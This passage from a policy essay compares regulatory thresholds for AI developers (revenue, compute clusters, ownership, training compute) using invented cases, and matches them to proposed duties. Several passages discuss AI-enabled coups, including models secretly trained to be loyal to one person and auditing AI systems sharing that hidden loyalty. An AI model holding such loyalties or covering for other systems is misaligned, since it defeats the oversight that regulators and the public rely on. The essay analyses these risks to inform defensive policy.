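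The side that bore the burden of proof lost in both cases, regulators against MetLife and ByteDance against the Commission. Two cases under different legal systems prove little. But when a company holds most of the evidence, as an AI developer would with its secret models, it makes sense to ask the company to produce it.

### The clouds that missed the numbers

The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission designate a company that does not meet the numerical thresholds. The Commission first did this in April 2024 with Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, which had slightly too few end users but 11 times the required number of business users.

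A much bigger test of the Digital Markets Act's thresholds began on 18 November 2025, when the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud computing services in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets* (2025), neither service met the thresholds. Both rent computing power to AI developers. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts their combined share of the European cloud market at 55%.

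Cloud services probably fell short because they sell mainly to businesses. If a hospital keeps its records on Azure, its patients depend on Azure too, but they are not Azure's customers and probably don't know it is involved. Counting users works well for a social network but misses a supplier whose importance comes from what others build on it. Counting an AI developer's users has the same weakness.

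In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that it should designate both services anyway. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their large and settled customer base, the cost of switching and the companies' wider range of businesses. It also says that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive in customers' choice of cloud, and that Amazon and Microsoft seem to keep much of the new demand within their own systems.

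Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* reports that both companies object. Amazon argues that the added burden could harm Europe's competitiveness, and Microsoft argues that the Commission has overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, partly agrees with Microsoft and wants Google investigated too. Google's cloud is smaller, but it strengthens a company already powerful in search, video and AI. A threshold applied to one service at a time can miss power that comes from owning several.

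The decision has been slow. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, a Reuters report from 30 November 2026, says the Commission would probably designate both services within weeks. It had not done so by early December. The companies would then have six months to comply, so the duties could hardly apply before the middle of 2027, about 19 months after the investigations began. When a company meets the numerical thresholds, the Commission normally has 45 working days to decide. The Commission used its judgement to identify cloud services that did not meet those thresholds, but an AI developer with a sudden lead might make it permanent in much less than 19 months.

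Designation may also bring the wrong duties. A third investigation is examining whether the Act's existing obligations can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing. According to Slaughter and May, it covers problems such as services that don't work with one another, restricted access to data and one-sided contracts. Even well-designed rules on these problems would mostly help customers leave their provider, and would not reveal who directs an AI developer's best model.

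### Staying just below the line

Size thresholds also give companies a reason to stay small, or to look small. The best-known evidence comes from *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen. In France, several labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Garicano and his colleagues found unusually many firms just below that threshold. In 2000, 416 manufacturers reported exactly 49 employees, while only 160 reported 50.

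They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost France about 3.4% of national income. The second figure falls to 1.3% if wages can drop freely to offset the expense, so more than half of it depends on assuming that they can't. The number of firms that really stayed small is also uncertain. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later found much less crowding below 50 employees in social security records than in the tax returns that firms fill in themselves. Many firms may have under-reported their staff rather than stayed small.

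Banks have reacted to thresholds too. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold for several years while it applied. It later bought other banks and passed $100 billion. In January 2024 it cut its dividend, partly to prepare for the stricter rules that apply above $100 billion, and reported unexpected losses on property loans. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day.

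Fast-growing AI developers have much less reason to limit their growth to stay under a threshold. Suppose that exceeding $500 million in revenue brings new duties that cost a developer $5 million a year, and that it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. An extra $25 million in revenue would cover the cost of the duties, so staying at $500 million would make sense only if the developer would otherwise take in less than $525 million. A developer growing by 50% a year would pass through that range in about six weeks.

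By contrast, a founder who wants exclusive access to a powerful model loses nothing by keeping the laboratory's sales below $500 million, and low sales may even help to keep the model secret.

### When success is the danger

Bank regulators use size thresholds mainly because they fear that a large bank will collapse. Their main remedy is to require more capital, which protects others by making the bank stronger. That remedy would help with AI only where the danger is similar, and a developer that gains too much power may do the most harm when its finances are strong. If Anthropic had to keep a large cash reserve, a hospital that relied on Claude could worry less about its supplier going bankrupt, but Anthropic would also be better able to outlast a regulator in court.

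The Digital Markets Act is a closer comparison than bank regulation, because a thriving gatekeeper can still mistreat its customers. However, the Act is meant to keep digital markets open and fair, so a company could follow every rule on data and competing products while its chief executive secretly used an internal model to plan a coup.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in banking than in AI. When the American thresholds missed the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, the government still closed the bank, guaranteed its deposits and found a buyer for most of its business within three weeks. It had a legal procedure for failed banks, and nobody at the bank could stop officials from using it. If a threshold missed a group that went on to seize power with AI, the officials responsible for correcting the mistake might no longer be in charge.

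## Testing the thresholds on the same cases and combining them

Lawmakers need to know in advance whom each kind of threshold would miss, and they can find out by applying all four to the same cases. Suppose a legislature is considering these tests:

- *Size*: the organisation and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million last year.
- *Cluster*: it owns or rents computing equal to at least 100,000 H100 chips.
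- *Ownership*: one person, company or government holds most of its votes or can appoint most of its board.
- *Capability*: it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a proxy for what the model can do.

The revenue and training figures match California's law, and the cluster figure matches the revoked Executive Order 14110.

### Seven cases

The organisations in this table are invented. "Yes" means that the test covers them.

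| Case | Size | Cluster | Ownership | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | No (no revenue) | No (40,000 chips) | Yes (one founder) | Yes (2 × 10^26) |
| Cloud company | Yes ($90 billion) | Yes (2 million) | No (dispersed) | No (trains nothing) |
| Giant developer | Yes ($40 billion) | Yes (1.5 million) | No (dispersed) | Yes (3 × 10^27) |
| Founder's company | Yes ($3 billion) | Yes (200,000) | Yes (60% of votes) | Yes (8 × 10^26) |
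| State-run project | No (no revenue) | Yes (300,000) | Yes (the government) | Yes (10^27) |
| Open-weight firm | No ($200 million) | No (30,000) | No (several investors) | Yes (1.5 × 10^26) |
| Insider group | Its firm only ($20 billion) | Its firm only (800,000) | No (dispersed) | Its firm only (2 × 10^27) |

The small laboratory poses the risk that a few people will seize power with AI that nobody else has. The ownership and capability tests cover this laboratory. The size test misses it because the laboratory sells nothing, and the cluster test misses it because the laboratory needs only 40,000 chips to train its model in about five months.

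The cloud company could turn its dominance into political influence, and only the size and cluster tests cover it. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, one anonymous expert warned that so many AI systems depend on a few very large providers that a governance failure could spread through many of them at once. Executive Order 14110 required such providers to report large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites this as evidence that governments can run a reporting scheme for cloud companies, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead.

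The giant developer poses the same risk of political influence, but the ownership test does not cover that developer because it has no dominant shareholder. All four tests cover the founder's company, which combines market dominance with the danger that one person will misuse a very capable model. Only the ownership test gives a regulator a reason to treat that company differently from the giant developer.

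The state-run project represents the route in which a government takes over or directs AI development. The cluster, ownership and capability tests would all catch it if the law applies to governments. New York's law covers only nongovernmental developers, and the New York State Legislature's bill to amend it also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported research computing consortium. American states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, so Congress would have to write the rule for a federal project.

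The open-weight firm fits the route in which people lose influence because institutions stop needing them. A cheap model that any company can run might speed up the replacement of workers, but it gives nobody exclusive access. Only the capability test covers this firm. If the aim is to prevent a small group from gaining power, covering it is mostly over-inclusion, although Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither concentrated access nor wide access is automatically safe. A regulator could learn more about the model's effects from the websites and cloud services that distribute it than from its developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that these distributors publish regular reports on downloads and use, because the developer of an open model often can't track either.

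The insider group could seize power from within a firm that three of the tests already cover. Those tests would not identify the group, and their results would not change if it started a secret project. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing thresholds based on training compute and found none that attached a duty to running a finished model. A group could therefore run a million copies of a model without triggering a new duty under those thresholds.

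The capability test catches the most cases, but that is partly because most of them involve a frontier model. It also can't distinguish the laboratory that keeps its model secret from the firm that publishes its own.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Researchers haven't agreed on the best single test. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three positions in the literature on compute thresholds. Some researchers support well-designed thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The paper suggests that hybrid tests might reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

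The result depends on whether lawmakers join the tests with "and" or "or". Applied to the seven cases, with the insider group's firm standing in for the group, the two kinds of rule produce these results:

| Tests joined | Covered by "and" | Covered by "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Size, capability | Giant, founder's company, insiders' firm | All seven |
| Ownership, capability | Laboratory, founder's company, state project | All except the cloud company |
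| Cluster, capability | Giant, founder's company, state project, insiders' firm | All seven |
| Size, ownership | Founder's company | All except the open-weight firm |
| All four | Founder's company | All seven |

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois impose their heaviest duties only on developers that meet both a size threshold and a capability threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that fewer developers counted as large after New York replaced a definition based on computing with one based on revenue. The combined test excludes the open-weight firm, the laboratory and the state project, and the last two are among the most worrying cases.

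If the rule joins size and capability with "or", it covers them all again, but size alone is then enough to qualify. The rule also covers the cloud company, which trains no model, and every supermarket chain with $500 million in sales.

"Size or ownership" seems to do even better, because it covers every case except the open-weight firm. But these cases leave out the thousands of harmless start-ups that an ownership test would also catch, such as the business that sells AI-written horoscopes.

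To see the trade-off in a larger invented industry, suppose there are 20 dangerous organisations and 1,000 harmless ones, and each of two tests catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly catches 10% of the harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent, an "and" rule catches about 13 dangerous organisations (0.8 × 0.8 × 20) and 10 harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000). An "or" rule catches about 19 dangerous ones and 190 harmless ones. In practice, the errors of size and capability tests probably overlap, since companies with more money tend to train larger models, so combining these two tests would change coverage less than the example suggests. Ownership is less closely related to size, so adding an ownership test makes more difference.

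An "and" rule also costs less to escape than an "or" rule. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million by keeping its revenue below the threshold and $200 million by training a weaker model. It could escape an "and" rule by limiting its revenue alone, at a cost of $20 million, but would have to do both to escape an "or" rule, at a cost of $220 million. A laboratory that never planned to sell anything loses nothing by staying below the revenue threshold, so it can escape the "and" rule at no cost.

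Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems with a nested test, such as "capability *and* either size or ownership". This test covers the laboratory, the giant, the founder's company, the state project and the insiders' firm. It leaves out the open-weight firm, the supermarkets and the horoscope business. Anthropic's proposed framework has this form, but with research spending instead of ownership. A nested test that starts with capability misses the cloud company, which would need its own rule.

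### The case for size as a separate basis

The cloud company is the best argument for letting size alone trigger duties. It has no frontier model and no controlling owner, yet hospitals, ministries and rival developers may all depend on it.

Size can also reveal dangers that tests of a model would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that serves hundreds of millions of people, companies and government agencies and handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attack on it could cause many other systems to fail, even if the model itself had no dangerous abilities. They are concerned with accidents and attacks, but a company whose product can stop so much activity probably also has leverage over anyone who wants to regulate it.

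An essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute supports the older argument that scale makes power impersonal. It compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which let millions of strangers deal with one another by reducing their lives to simple summaries, such as a price or an official category. These systems are often indifferent to individuals. AI models have a similar weakness. Developers train them to do well on average, so they can do worse in rare situations and for small groups.

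Suppose fifty banks use different models to assess loan applications. One bank might reject an applicant with an unusual work history while another accepts her. If all fifty buy the same supplier's model, they may all reject her for the same reason. But the essay also credits large impersonal systems with letting people solve problems together on an unprecedented scale, and it doesn't propose a size threshold. It gives a better reason for a right of appeal against widely used models than for a limit on their developers' size.

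One objection is that heavy duties could entrench the companies they are meant to restrain. A duty that costs $20 million a year takes 4% of revenue from a company with $500 million but only 0.05% from the giant with $40 billion, so the giant's smaller rivals would suffer most. Large companies might also influence the rules. An article in Lawfare discusses a proposed self-regulatory organisation for AI whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body or the body to stifle the industry. The article argues that government supervision and careful design of the body's governance can reduce both dangers.

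The entrenchment objection is strong when compliance has a high fixed cost, such as an annual audit. It is much weaker when the duty helps competitors, for example by requiring a cloud company to offer everybody the same terms. Lawmakers can also increase duties in steps, as bank regulators do.

Another objection is that limiting private companies may give more power to the state. Requiring developers to file reports gives the government little power, but letting it decide who may train a model gives it a great deal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes authorising only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky systems, and suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part. An official with that authority could punish a developer for political reasons. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy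 group ARI, claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, developers have good reason to please the administration, because they can't know which criteria they must meet.

The danger is greatest if the government replaces several developers with a single project. Davidson and his co-authors explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that outsiders would then struggle to check the project's systems for secret loyalties, because nobody else would understand the techniques as well. The project couldn't reliably audit itself either, since the auditing AI systems might share the same loyalty. With several developers, each company's systems could monitor the others'. *AI-Enabled Coups* accepts that a single project could slow the race between companies and protect models better from theft, but counts the risk of a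 coup as a reason against centralisation.

Lawmakers can answer much of the objection about state power by applying the same duties to public projects, publishing the criteria for any restriction, and letting courts review decisions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recommends dividing power among people, states, companies and advanced AI systems so that each checks the others. AI systems may not belong on that list, but we can still ask who would gain the power that large companies lose under any size rule. The paper's proposals assume a liberal democracy, however. Where courts and legislatures are weak, a rule that gives officials more discretion over large developers could concentrate power further.

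### The case for size as a filter

Most existing laws use size to spare small developers. Most of SB 53's duties, for example, apply only to large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The capability test selects developers whose models might be dangerous, and the size test then narrows these to those that can afford lawyers and auditors.

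This division gives the regulator fewer companies to supervise and more time for each. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger based only on the company's characteristics, but they consider a mixed law a sensible intermediate step. Under such a law, a model triggers duties for the whole company.

However, the size filter would exempt a laboratory that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing. The reasons for exempting small developers, that they are less dangerous or less able to pay, do not apply to it. Its founders could pay for a $20 million audit several times over. A better filter for expensive duties would count the money a developer has raised and spent as well as its revenue. For cheap duties, lawmakers could drop the filter.

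### The case for giving size no role

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a compute threshold already exempts most small firms. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If the capability test also exempts most small firms, a revenue filter mainly exempts developers that can afford to build a frontier model but haven't started selling it.

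The argument depends on frontier training staying expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that years of progress through ever-larger training runs made the field relatively centralised and easy to observe, because developers needed scarce chips and energy that regulators could track. If computing became much cheaper, many more small firms could cross the threshold. Lawmakers could raise the threshold, but they would then be more likely to miss efficient developers.

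People who want to give size no role can also argue that regulators should measure the sources of power directly. Regulators could check whether customers can leave, whether insiders have a better model than everyone else, and how many people must agree before anybody can change the model. A company that passed all these tests would have no extra duties, however large it was. These tests fit the concern about concentrated power better than a revenue threshold does.

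Its weakness is that a regulator needs information before it can measure anything. The European Commission took about seven months to reach even a preliminary view on two cloud services already known to be large. Without a size threshold, a regulator would first have to suspect a company, then persuade the company to release the evidence or a court to order its release. A size threshold can solve this problem by setting which companies must provide evidence. Size should therefore be a separate trigger for reporting duties, but not for heavy restrictions on companies whose customers can easily leave.

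### Matching triggers to duties

A light duty can have a broad trigger because over-inclusion does little harm. A heavy one needs several conditions, or a finding by a regulator that a company can challenge. Published proposals describe the following duties, but most don't say which threshold should activate them:

| Duty | Suitable trigger | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership disclosure | Capability alone | New York requires disclosure but adds a revenue test; dropping it is an inference from the cases |
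| Records of internal AI use | Capability and substantial computing for the organisation's own work | Forethought proposes the records; the trigger is inferred |
| Approval by several people | Capability, then the type of use and its computing | Forethought proposes more approvals for larger projects; the rest is inferred |
| Fair access terms | Customers' dependence, with size deciding who must report on it | Narechania and Sitaraman propose the duty; the trigger is inferred |
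| Structural separation | Customers' dependence and ownership of a competing business | Narechania and Sitaraman propose the duty; the exact trigger is inferred |

*Ownership disclosure* costs so little that the small laboratory should have to provide it. A state-run project has no shareholders, but it could name the officials who can order changes to its models. New York's law would need adjusting if it covered smaller developers. The New York State Senate's text makes large developers pay the cost of administering the law in "pro rata shares", but doesn't define the basis for those shares. If ten developers divided $10 million equally, each would pay $1 million, which would burden a small laboratory far more than the giant. Charging them in proportion to their spending would avoid this.

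*Recording internal AI use* is the most useful duty for finding an insider group. Forethought wants developers to record who uses their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and to share these records with trusted outsiders. New York normally requires only that large developers send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A threshold for these records could apply to any organisation that has a frontier model and uses at least 10,000 H100-equivalents for its own work. This would cover the small laboratory but not a cloud company that only rents out chips. Someone outside the organisation should hold a copy, because senior insiders could otherwise delete the evidence. The records would miss work on unauthorised systems, so employees need legal protection when they report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*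 notes that many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. They might therefore not protect an employee who reports that a model was secretly trained to be loyal to one person, which Forethought observes may not be illegal.

Whether to require *approval by several people* should depend on what someone wants to do with a model. Forethought suggests that AI systems could refuse to help with certain research, such as producing a model without safeguards, unless several people approve. Projects that use more computing could need more approvals and closer review. Forethought also suggests that military orders to autonomous weapons could pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto.

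These approvals slow down legitimate work, and Forethought warns that burdensome rules are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, so it makes sense to require approvals for only a few sensitive uses. The approvers also need some independence, because their signatures provide little protection if a founder can immediately dismiss all three. For the most sensitive uses, one approver could be an outside auditor or, in a state-run project, someone the legislature appoints.

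*Fair access terms* can mean two things, and each needs its own trigger. A hospital needs reasonable prices and time to move to another supplier, so the trigger should be how much it depends on its current one. The public also has an interest in preventing insiders from being the only people with a very capable model, and there the trigger should be the gap between the best systems inside and outside the developer. Forethought would vary access by capability. It would share strategy tools widely, give hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems, and let several government bodies oversee AI for weapons development without releasing it. Equal prices would do nothing about the small laboratory, which has no customers, and the cloud company has no models to share.

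*Structural separation* needs the strictest trigger because a mistaken break-up is hard to reverse. Narechania and Sitaraman's rule against cloud companies selling competing models is one form of separation. Forethought also favours having separate companies handle different stages of AI production, so that no single company makes all the decisions. Size alone would be a poor trigger. The cloud company in the first table has the highest revenue of the seven cases, but it trains no models, so there would be nothing to separate. If it bought the giant developer, its revenue would rise from $90 billion to $130 billion, but more importantly, it could withhold chips from companies competing with its own models.
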